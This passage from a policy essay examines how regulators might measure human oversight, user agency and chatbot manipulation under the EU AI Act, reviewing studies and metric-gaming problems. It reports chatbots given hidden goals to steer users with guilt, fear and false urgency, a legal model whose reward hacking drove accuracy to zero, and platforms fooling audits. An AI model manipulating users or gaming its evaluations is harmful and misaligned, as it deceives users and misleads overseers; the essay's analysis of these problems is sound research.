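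It does that only if reviewers actually correct the machine, and Article 14 requires only that they be able to. Some of the worst results come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in practice, because the suggestions were always right for the first ten images, which built trust, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40. But it shows that expertise does not fully protect readers from wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare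 professionals in which correct advice helped greatly and wrong advice pushed accuracy below what they achieved unaided.

Recruiters and bankers had almost the opposite problem, in that they often disregarded the AI's advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favored men and Germans. Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice.

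Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one, even though the researchers had told them which they were using and warned them that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, participants favored women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. Awareness of automation bias consists largely of such warnings, and this one did not protect the applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people partly overrode the AI to suit their own prejudices. In their data, however, those prejudices influenced decisions about equally with and without AI. The Commission's own researchers ran this study, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough.

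Some results are better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against a debtor who had not responded. On one difficult requirement, accuracy rose from 78% without AI to roughly 88% with it. Assisted reviewers trusted the AI slightly too much when it was wrong, but did better overall. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, probably by using information that the algorithm lacked. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare workers who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice.

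Regulators can't judge human oversight just by how often reviewers override a tool, because the override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right, and two reviewers each override 100. If the first reviewer overrides exactly the 100 wrong ones, all 1,000 final decisions are right. If the second overrides ten wrong ones and 90 right ones, as someone choosing at random would on average, only 820 are right, which is worse than the tool alone. Both have an override rate of 10%. Telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in hiring, for example, employers seldom know this.

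Human oversight depends on the reviewer's working conditions as well as the reviewer's ability. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) corrected an AI's suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, so a company could weaken oversight by requiring a form for each correction. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight also depends on which outputs reach reviewers. Even an excellent reviewer cannot fix a mistake that the system never flags. A company could have either problem and still meet a requirement to appoint a competent human, which is why the article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of whether oversight works.

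### What one transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, and HumanAgencyBench grades a single reply, but agency belongs to a person and develops over years. A rate per conversation does not even show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has 1,000 conversations a year and 0.076% of all conversations are severe. If the severe ones fall on people at random, about 53% of users will have at least one that year. But if one user in 1,000 has them in 76% of their conversations, the overall rate is the same and only 0.1% of users are affected. The first case might call for a general change to the chatbot, and the second for finding and helping a small group in serious trouble.

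Influence can also grow as people stop questioning what they read. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a pre-launch check that no single answer can do much harm will miss this, because the chatbot's answers change how readily the user accepts the next one. Asking a chatbot to draft one difficult message is harmless for most people. But someone who has done it for two years may no longer know what they would have written themselves, even though the latest transcript would look just like the first.

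Several trials now follow people over time and can detect such changes. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 participants discussed personal matters for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Compared with the neutral group, those with the flattering AI became more inclined to ask it for advice relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This seems to be largely because they felt understood, rather than because they became more certain.

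Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did the reverse, paying 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants. The control group gave them up for a single day and the rest for two weeks. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and saw more people, although most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. At the end of the two weeks, the groups did not differ in how autonomous or competent they felt. Two weeks later, when everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group reported feeling more autonomous and competent than the control group.

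This is some of the most direct evidence so far that everyday AI use affects people's sense of agency, but it is fragile. The effect on autonomy was small and barely reached statistical significance, only 442 participants answered the final survey, and dropout was higher in the control group. The study also measured autonomy by how autonomous people felt, so it has the same weakness as the daily users' reports of increased agency.

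Other trials have found less. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a four-week study by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but people who were already struggling may have used it more. In a five-week trial in 2024, participants assigned to social and emotional conversations with AI grew more attached to it but did not report more dependency. Because five weeks may be too short for dependency to develop, the researchers surveyed the same people a year later for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), this time to find out what predicted problematic use.

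## Manipulation and the attempts to measure it

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, so it directly threatens human agency. The EU's AI Act bans some forms of it without setting any score. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to measure it in experiments with 10,101 people and found that a chatbot's use of manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of how many people changed their minds.

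### Hard cases

The boundaries separating manipulation from rational persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging are disputed. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a hard case for each.

*Rational persuasion* offers facts and arguments that a person can examine. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give a smoker no new information and work mainly through fear, yet they are not obviously manipulative. One explanation is that an emotional appeal is manipulative only when the emotion does not suit the situation, and fear is a fitting response to the dangers of smoking.

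*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats *deception*, which is deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Teenagers can press a friend to smoke without telling any lies, and with the friend knowing exactly what they want, but most people would still call this manipulation. It impairs the friend's reasoning only in the sense that the friend gives in against their better judgment.

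*Coercion* forcibly restricts a person's options. Suppose a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient agrees to take it because they are intimidated, not convinced. This falls short of coercion because refusing would have been awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so. Some philosophers class it as manipulation by pressure.

*Nudging* means changing how a choice is presented while leaving every option open. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation will probably get consent more often than one who says that 10% die. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to phrase the risk one way or the other. Philosophers disagree on whether it is manipulative to pick the wording that is more likely to get consent.

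These disputes affect measurement, because two careful people can read the same message and disagree about whether to count it as manipulation. Many definitions also require an intention to manipulate, which is hard to apply to software. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a definition that might fit better, in which people manipulate when they influence others without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. A company that trained a chatbot to persuade and never checked how it did so could meet that definition.

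### A ban without a score

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, in Article 5, has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from a German regulator. Two days later came the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not legally binding. They divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

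1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

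A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm.

The Act does not define "significant harm". Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead some to suicidal behavior could meet this threshold. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking does not meet it, because its users suffer only temporary discomfort. The Act therefore permits some manipulation. Other EU laws may still apply, since consumer law covers misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm.

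The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out that nobody has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines note that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from being rewarded for responses that people liked. But the ban does not apply if the manipulative behavior is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions.

Harmful manipulation is also one of the four risks in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Akbulut and colleagues read both the AI Act and the code as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

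### What a regulator would have to show

National authorities enforce the ban, on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority usually asks how a technique would affect an average member of the group concerned. The European Commission takes this approach from consumer law, where it is "not a statistical test", so a company can violate the ban without having misled a set percentage of people. There must still be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision, and from the decision to the harm.

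Suppose a lender's chatbot tells customers, falsely, that an expensive loan is available only today. Transcripts would show that it made the claim. To show that the claim changed decisions, an authority would want to know what customers would have done without it, and the best evidence might be the lender's own trial of the chatbot with and without the false deadline. If 14% of customers took the loan with the deadline and 10% without it, then about four in every 14 borrowers who saw the deadline took the loan because of it, assuming that it put nobody off, but the trial would not identify which ones. Evidence of harm would have to come from other sources, such as records of missed payments.

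The guidelines allow the authority to act before harm occurs. It can rely on scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in real life. It should also consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what the company did to prevent it. Experiments on manipulation could therefore serve as evidence. Developers can run them in the laboratory, because the Act does not cover research done before a system goes on the market.

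### The DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. The studies had 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, this was how far they supported a proposal. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of three groups:

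- *Explicit steering.* The participant talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- *Non-explicit steering.* The chatbot had the same kind of hidden goal, but no instructions to use those tactics. It also had orders not to deceive the participant or make up information.
- *Control.* The participant read cards that favored one side and did not use AI.

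Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment. They believed the stakes were real, but the researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told them so at the end.

The researchers counted a belief as *flipped* if the participant started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as *strengthened* if the participant started on the same side, or at the midpoint, and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. Someone who began at 60 would have to reach 80. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of participants:

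| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave up bonus money to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
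| Invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Asked to see a health adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial pack | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The paper reports these effects as *odds ratios*. In finance, 327 participants in the explicit group flipped and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. In the card group, 153 flipped and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 3.44, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 4.51. People in the explicit group were a little less than twice as likely to flip (65% compared with 35%), not 3.44 times as likely.

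In policy and finance, both chatbots changed beliefs significantly more than the cards did. Effects on behavior were smaller. The largest was in finance, where explicit steering raised the odds of investing the bonus by about half. The difference in donations in the policy studies was small enough to be due to chance.

In health, only the chatbot with explicit steering flipped significantly more beliefs than the cards. The other chatbot strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and not very helpful, perhaps because of Gemini's built-in safety restrictions on health topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

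### Propensity and efficacy

The experiments measured two things that people often confuse. *Propensity* is how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics, which the researchers call cues. *Efficacy* is how much people change their beliefs or behavior.

To measure propensity, a language model checked every chatbot response in the policy studies for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt either their own perception or the information around them. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. In the non-explicit condition, the chatbot had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, so the 8.8% does not estimate how often Gemini manipulates ordinary users. In simulated policy conversations where the chatbot's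 only instruction was to help the user decide, the rate was 1.9%.

Explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses with a manipulative cue, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) does not consistently predict how well it succeeds (efficacy).

That conclusion is well supported for public policy, though the studies could have missed a moderate effect. The explicit group flipped about three percentage points more often, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from three points less to nine points more. The evidence from the other subjects is weaker, because the researchers did not count cues there. In health, 55% of participants flipped under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering, a large and significant difference.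 Manipulative cues may have caused it, but participants also rated the explicitly steered chatbot as more knowledgeable, so it may simply have argued better.

The researchers also compared individual conversations about policy. People were less likely to move toward the chatbot's side when it had appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it had attacked an out-group or cast doubt on information from others. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of cues and outcomes they tested. The chatbot may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, in which case the appeals did not cause the resistance.

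The counts are also uncertain. The model used to detect cues was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set made up largely of difficult ones. When experts labeled some of the difficult responses, their agreement with the model was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with ordinary people was slightly worse than chance. Low agreement is to be expected for a concept with so many hard cases.

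### If the count became a target

Once the software exists, a developer can count cues in thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone, whereas a trial like DeepMind's needs hundreds of participants for each topic and country. A regulator that wanted a number for manipulation would therefore be tempted to use the count.

Suppose a rule requires fewer than 15% of a chatbot's responses to contain manipulative cues. Out of 1,000 responses from one chatbot, 200 appeal to guilt or fear, and another 100 attack an out-group or sources of information. Its developer trains it to stop appealing to guilt and fear. The rate falls from 30% to 10%, and the chatbot passes. But the remaining cues are the ones that correlated with more belief change in DeepMind's data. If those correlations reflect causes, this would be a case of causal Goodhart, since the developer would have lowered the cue rate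 without reducing the chatbot's influence on people.

Reducing the number of manipulative cues could still be worthwhile, because few people want a chatbot that tries to make them feel guilty. But reporting a lower count as proof that people are safer from manipulation would be a mistake.

Using efficacy as the target would cause a different problem, because it counts honest persuasion as well as manipulation. Someone who moves money to the safer fund because the chatbot explained its advantages clearly counts the same as someone who moves it because the chatbot frightened them. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. They also cite research by Hackenburg and others in which factually rich answers were one of the main things that made a chatbot persuasive. A rule against changing people's minds would therefore penalize informative chatbots, and an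 unhelpful chatbot could easily comply with it. In the health studies, participants rated the chatbots' helpfulness at about 3 out of 5, compared with more than 4 in the policy studies, and the chatbots with the lower ratings were also less persuasive.

The control group adds to this difficulty. Its cards were one-sided but could not answer questions, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from conversation itself. To isolate the effect of manipulation, the researchers would have needed another group with a chatbot that openly argued for the same side using only accurate evidence.

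### Benchmarks without people

Some tests of manipulation do not involve human participants. DarkBench (Kran et al., 2025) gives a model single prompts and checks its replies for manipulative design patterns. These include sycophancy, tactics for keeping users engaged, and "sneaking", such as changing the meaning of a text while appearing only to rephrase it.

A benchmark of this kind is useful for comparing models because every model receives the same prompts. A developer can run it before each release and see whether the new version flatters users more than the last one did. The benchmark can also include prompts that would be unethical to try on people. If a model often tries to keep users talking when they want to leave, that is worth knowing whether or not the tactic works.

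But DarkBench measures only propensity. It cannot show whether anyone believed the flattery or stayed longer because of it, and because it tests single replies, it cannot show what a chatbot does after ten minutes of resistance. Other benchmarks use longer conversations with simulated users, but DeepMind's results suggest caution here as well. When a language model played the participant, 64.5% of responses contained cues under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from real ones.

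### What trials cannot test

Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they cannot directly test the "significant harm" condition of the EU's ban. DeepMind's participants could lose at most a few dollars of bonus money, and they were choosing between invented products. Someone who gives up a small bonus after a short chat might refuse to risk their savings. But a chatbot that someone has trusted for a year might have far more influence than an unfamiliar one in a survey. The studies also did not cover companionship, romance or mental health, and Sharma and colleagues found that relationships were among the subjects with the most potential for disempowerment.

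Results differed between countries on every outcome in all three subjects. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the United Kingdom and the United States differed significantly from each other in only five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act on them, so even the two measures of efficacy gave opposite results.

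These comparisons do not show that manipulation works better in one country than in another. They combine the groups, apparently including the people who read cards, so they may reflect how readily participants in each country change their answers or spend a bonus, regardless of what they read. The policies, funds and bonus amounts also varied by country. Still, a European regulator would have little reason to assume that a result from the United States or India applies in France.

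### When nobody is moved

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *outcome harm*, such as a bad decision, from *process harm*, which they say manipulation always causes because it does not respect a person's ability to deliberate. On this view, a guilt trip is harmful even if its target ignores it. The EU's ban, however, applies only if significant harm occurs or is likely.

One argument for counting failed attempts is that they may predict successful ones. If 1% of 100 million daily conversations contained an attempt, and 1% of those attempts worked, manipulation would still change 10,000 decisions a day. But this argument assumes that attempts predict outcomes, and DeepMind's own policy results weaken that assumption. The stronger argument is that manipulation is wrong for reasons other than its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has left an abusive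 partner in her mind but is tempted to return. A friend manipulates her into staying away. She is better off, and the friend may have been right to do it, yet it would have been better to help her without manipulation. If so, harm to the target cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong.

In that example, though, the manipulation worked. If a chatbot tries to frighten someone and they just laugh, it has not impaired their reasoning, and it seems odd to say it has harmed them. A person's attempt can be wrong because of what they intended, but it is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything. Counting every attempt would also mean counting trivial ones. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen considers calming an insecure person by non-rational means to be manipulation, and sees nothing typically bad about such influence.

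A person may resist a guilt trip and still come away upset or less trusting of accurate information. A scale that records only their opinion of a policy would miss both effects. Developers have good grounds to treat manipulative attempts as faults to fix, both because of these effects and because a model's behavior is most of what anyone can observe before its release. But a fine of up to 7% of a company's turnover calls for evidence that the attempts affect people.

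## Designing metrics that are harder to distort

A regulator that wants to base fines on a metric can try to choose one that is hard to distort. Most of the methods predate AI and come from schools, hospitals and companies whose staff had learned to game their targets. They work best for values that people already measure, but some could also help with metrics for human agency and manipulation.

### Two sets of design advice

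Thomas and Uminsky recommend that an organization use a slate of metrics and not reduce them to a single score. They also recommend combining the metrics with qualitative accounts from users, because nobody can foresee all of a system's effects on people or choose metrics in advance that cover them all. Finally, they say the organization should involve the people most affected in designing the metrics, not just show them the results.

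*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) sets out a longer procedure. The designers work out what causes what in the system, who has a stake in it and what the goal is. If the people in charge want incompatible things, no metric can represent their goal, so they need to agree on a compromise before anything is measured. The designers then list possible measures, ask what each one leaves out, imagine how somebody would game it (Manheim calls this "pre-gaming"), and set a date to review the result.

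Manheim also says a good metric should be cheap, available, quick, simple, fair, trusted and hard to corrupt. These aims conflict. For example, keeping a metric secret makes it harder to game, but people may think it unfair. Manheim argues from examples, not experiments, so most of the evidence on particular methods comes from other work.

The methods address different Goodhart mechanisms. Selecting for high scores may also select for errors in the metric (regressional). The metric may stop tracking the value outside its usual range (extremal). It may be only a symptom of the value, so that someone can change the metric without changing the value (causal). People may also game the metric (adversarial).

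| Method | Mechanisms it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Measure closer to the outcome | Regressional, causal |
| Use several metrics | Regressional, adversarial |
| Fix the analysis in advance | Regressional, adversarial |
| Report a range | Regressional, adversarial |
| Keep test cases secret or change them | Adversarial |
| Sample cases at random | Adversarial |
| Set a floor instead of maximizing | Extremal |

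### Measuring closer to the outcome

A metric with fewer steps between it and the value it represents has fewer places to diverge from that value. Nutrition researchers can ask people what they ate, which is cheap but inaccurate, or measure the nutrients in their bodies. The hospital software improved in the same way when researchers trained it to predict chronic conditions instead of costs, which nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

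But outcomes are often slow or expensive to observe, so companies look for a faster substitute. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for online experiments, looks for groups of users in which the fast metric gives the wrong signal about the slow outcome. A good overall correlation can hide such groups. Suppose a chatbot developer uses thumbs-up ratings to predict whether users will still stand by a decision a month later. The ratings might work for 95% of users but mislead for the 5% who were in distress when they asked.

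This method can help measure manipulation. A trial with a control group measures whether a chatbot changed people's decisions, which is closer to the harm than a count of guilt trips, though it cannot separate manipulation from good advice. The method helps less with agency, because the outcome is how someone runs their life over years, but a developer has to decide on a release within weeks. Thomas and Uminsky mention that SoftBank uses performance metrics for three different time horizons. A chatbot developer could similarly ask users for a rating on the day, after a month and after a year.

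### Several metrics that check one another

Manheim distinguishes *diversification* (using several measures) from *aggregation* (combining them into one score). Aggregation makes comparison easy, but lets a good result on one measure offset a bad one on another. It can also reverse a ranking, as in an example Manheim cites from American education, where some areas with worse overall results were doing better for every subgroup of students.

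*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper about paying AI agents for their work, proves a simple result about why several checks reduce gaming. Suppose check number k catches a false claim with probability sₖ, the checks are independent, and a claim that any check catches brings no profit. A false claim is then profitable only if every check misses it, so the share of claims that can be profitably false is at most

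(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

A check that catches half of all false claims lets the other 50% through. Three such checks let through only 12.5% if they are independent. But if all three rely on the same manager's ratings, a company that fakes the ratings can pass them all, and 50% of false claims still get through. Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5% of honest companies, together they flag about 14%.

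Independent checks on a metric are hard to design. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained to maximize a score based on surface features of its answers. Accuracy fell on all 16 legal tasks, reaching zero on nine. A separate diagnostic score was meant to reveal this kind of problem. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training, but afterwards nearly every answer scored about 0.99 and almost all were wrong, so the diagnostic no longer distinguished between answers. The paper concludes that such a check has to be structurally independent of the metric it monitors.

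Official figures showed that English emergency departments saw 90% of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had been seen that quickly. The hospitals had no control over the patients' answers, so the survey could expose a problem that more hospital data might have missed.

Thomas and Uminsky also cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. They do not report whether gaming fell. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the question of how to combine several proxies into a more robust one to future research.

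Adding a metric for human agency may help mainly by making companies less likely to neglect agency in favor of what is already measured. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science and art add nothing to the score, and even a crude measure such as hours of art lessons gives the school a reason not to cut those lessons. Similarly, a rough agency score could give a company that now gets credit only for passing a bias test a reason to protect human agency. The score would have to be used alongside other metrics, because a company that maximized it alone might train its chatbot to recite warnings.

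### A hiring tool judged on one metric, then on three

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that half of each group could do well. A tool decides who gets a three-month trial. It selects 50 men, 40 of whom can do the job. Forty of the women have had a career break, and the tool rejects all of them. It treats the other 60 women exactly as it treats the men and selects 30, of whom 24 can do the job. The impact ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

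A regulator that looks only at the impact ratio requires it to reach 0.8. The employer gives trials to ten more women it knows are unqualified and lets them go after three months, rather than fixing the way the tool handles career breaks. The ratio rises to 0.8 and the employer passes, but no qualified woman benefits.

The regulator now adds two metrics, error rates and job performance. Error rates are based on an independent skills test of all applicants, and job performance is the share of selected people who do well in the trial. The last column of the table shows a different response, explained below.

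| | Men | Women, original tool | Women, ten added | Women, new job ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Selected | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Impact ratio | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Qualified but rejected | 20% | 52% | 52% | 20% |
| Unqualified but selected | 20% | 12% | 32% | 20% |
| Selected and did well | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% |

The trick shows up in both new metrics. The tool still rejects 52% of qualified women but only 20% of qualified men, and the women it selects now do worse in the job than the men it selects.

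The employer then passes on all three by rewriting the job ad to require five years of unbroken employment. The 40 women with career breaks do not apply, and none of the men has had a career break. The tool treats the remaining 60 women as it treats the men, so every gap disappears. Yet the employer still selects the same 30 women as at the start, and the 20 qualified women with career breaks are no better off.

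All three metrics fail because they count only people who applied. A fourth metric, the number of women who apply, would show the drop from 100 to 60. Asking women who read the ad why they did not apply would also reveal it, and Thomas and Uminsky recommend collecting this kind of qualitative account. A pre-gaming exercise might have exposed the weakness before the regulator published the rule.

The error rates are also harder to get than the example suggests, because employers seldom know how rejected applicants would have performed. Without a good skills test, an auditor could ask the employer to give trials to a random sample of the people it rejected. With the original tool, about 37% of the rejected women would do well, compared with 20% of the rejected men. The trials would be expensive for the employer, and a small sample would give only a rough estimate.

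### Choosing the most flattering metric

A company that uses several metrics can publish only the one that makes it look best. In the example, the employer could report that 80% of the men and 80% of the women it selects do well, and leave out the impact ratio of 0.6. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* cites a list of more than 20 metrics for fairness alone, so the employer would have many others to choose from.

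*Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two ways a company can make an unfair tool appear fair. It can keep the same metric but try different ways of applying it until a test comes out well, or it can switch between metrics. Either method is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. If an unfair tool has a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent analyses, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one.

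The usual safeguard is for the company or the regulator to write down the metric, the groups, the cut-off and the treatment of missing data before anyone sees the results. *Fairness Hacking* argues that hacking within one metric is a form of p-hacking, so the protections that scientists use against p-hacking, such as demanding stronger evidence when somebody has run many tests, should work here too.

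Those protections do not determine which metric a regulator should choose, because different fairness metrics reflect different views of what fairness is. Requiring a company to pass all of them would not work either, since they conflict whenever the groups' base rates differ. The regulator has to decide which gaps matter most and how large each may be. The draft European standard leaves that choice to the provider, though it requires the provider to set its tolerances before testing. A provider could still test privately first and then choose a metric it knows it will pass. Testing on applicants who arrive after the provider has registered its plan would make this harder.

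Fixing the metric in advance has a drawback, because everyone then knows what to aim at. Manheim describes the opposite approach, where the evaluator picks the metric after people have acted. This makes gaming difficult but leaves room for favoritism. Manheim's compromise is to publish a list of measures beforehand and set only their weights afterwards, if necessary by a lottery whose rules are also public. A hiring company would know that the impact ratio, error rates and job performance could all count, but not how much. If a lottery set the weights, the company might well object that chance had decided whether it passed.

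Researchers can decide on their analysis in advance as easily when measuring agency and manipulation as when measuring fairness. Doing so would have made the DeepMind findings on individual manipulative cues more convincing.

### Reporting a range

Another reply to the objection is to publish the results of every reasonable analysis. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) adapts a method from psychology called *multiverse analysis*. Researchers list the decisions involved in designing or evaluating a system, such as which people to leave out, and calculate the fairness metric for every combination of options. Three cut-offs, four ways of handling missing data and two ways of grouping people would give 24 results. In a case study on predicting public health-care coverage, choices about the evaluation alone led to very different fairness scores for the same model. A reader who sees all the results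 can tell whether a company's published figure is typical or the best one.

A range can also show the effect of chance, or of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, but a rule based on a range has to specify which end counts. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.76 to 1.32. If the law required the lower end to be above 0.8, this employer would fail. If it required only the upper end to be above 0.8, an employer that selected 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women would pass. Small employers would tend to fail the first rule and pass the second, so a range is better for informing readers than for triggering a penalty.

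Reporting a range is even more important for measures of agency than for measures of fairness. For example, publishing the share of severely disempowering conversations under several definitions would show how much that share depends on where the rater sets the threshold.

### Secret tests and changing tests

Schools keep exam questions secret and write new ones each year so that students have to learn the subject. Manheim thinks secrecy can work when people understand the goal but not the exact measure. Secrecy becomes less effective as they work out what the evaluators reward, so a secret test is most useful the first time it is used.

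Meta's response to Japanese regulators shows what can happen when a company knows how it will be checked. In 2024 the regulators were unhappy about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. Internal documents described in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters report, show that Meta worked to make such ads "not findable". According to Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals*, the company identified the keywords and celebrity names regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and removed the fraudulent ads it found. Meta said the removals were genuine enforcement. This did remove some scams, but searches for those terms would no longer show how many remained elsewhere.

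Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, tested how far secret data can protect an audit. They assume that a platform can give the auditor different answers than it gives ordinary users. The auditor has a set of cases with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if the platform gets too many wrong. The auditor has to keep these cases private, because a platform that knows them can always pick answers that look both fair and accurate.

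Private cases help, but often not enough. In experiments with employment records and photographs of celebrities, a platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups through manipulation. Models that haven't been manipulated also make mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate some wrong answers, and a platform can hide its changes among them. On the easy task of detecting smiles, unmanipulated models made few mistakes, and the unfairness a platform could hide fell toward zero as the auditor used more cases. In the other experiments, a platform could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor used 5,000 cases. Hiring is probably closer to the difficult tasks, since nobody can predict job performance very accurately.

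The best ways to fake fairness in these experiments were standard methods for making a model fairer, which the platform applied to the auditor's cases but not to its users.

Secret prompts could also help in testing chatbots for manipulation, because developers cannot train a model on prompts they have never seen. But secret prompts would not correct a bad scoring rule. For example, new prompts for HumanAgencyBench's test of clarifying questions would still favor a chatbot that always asks one, unless some of the simulated users had already explained everything.

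### Sampling cases at random

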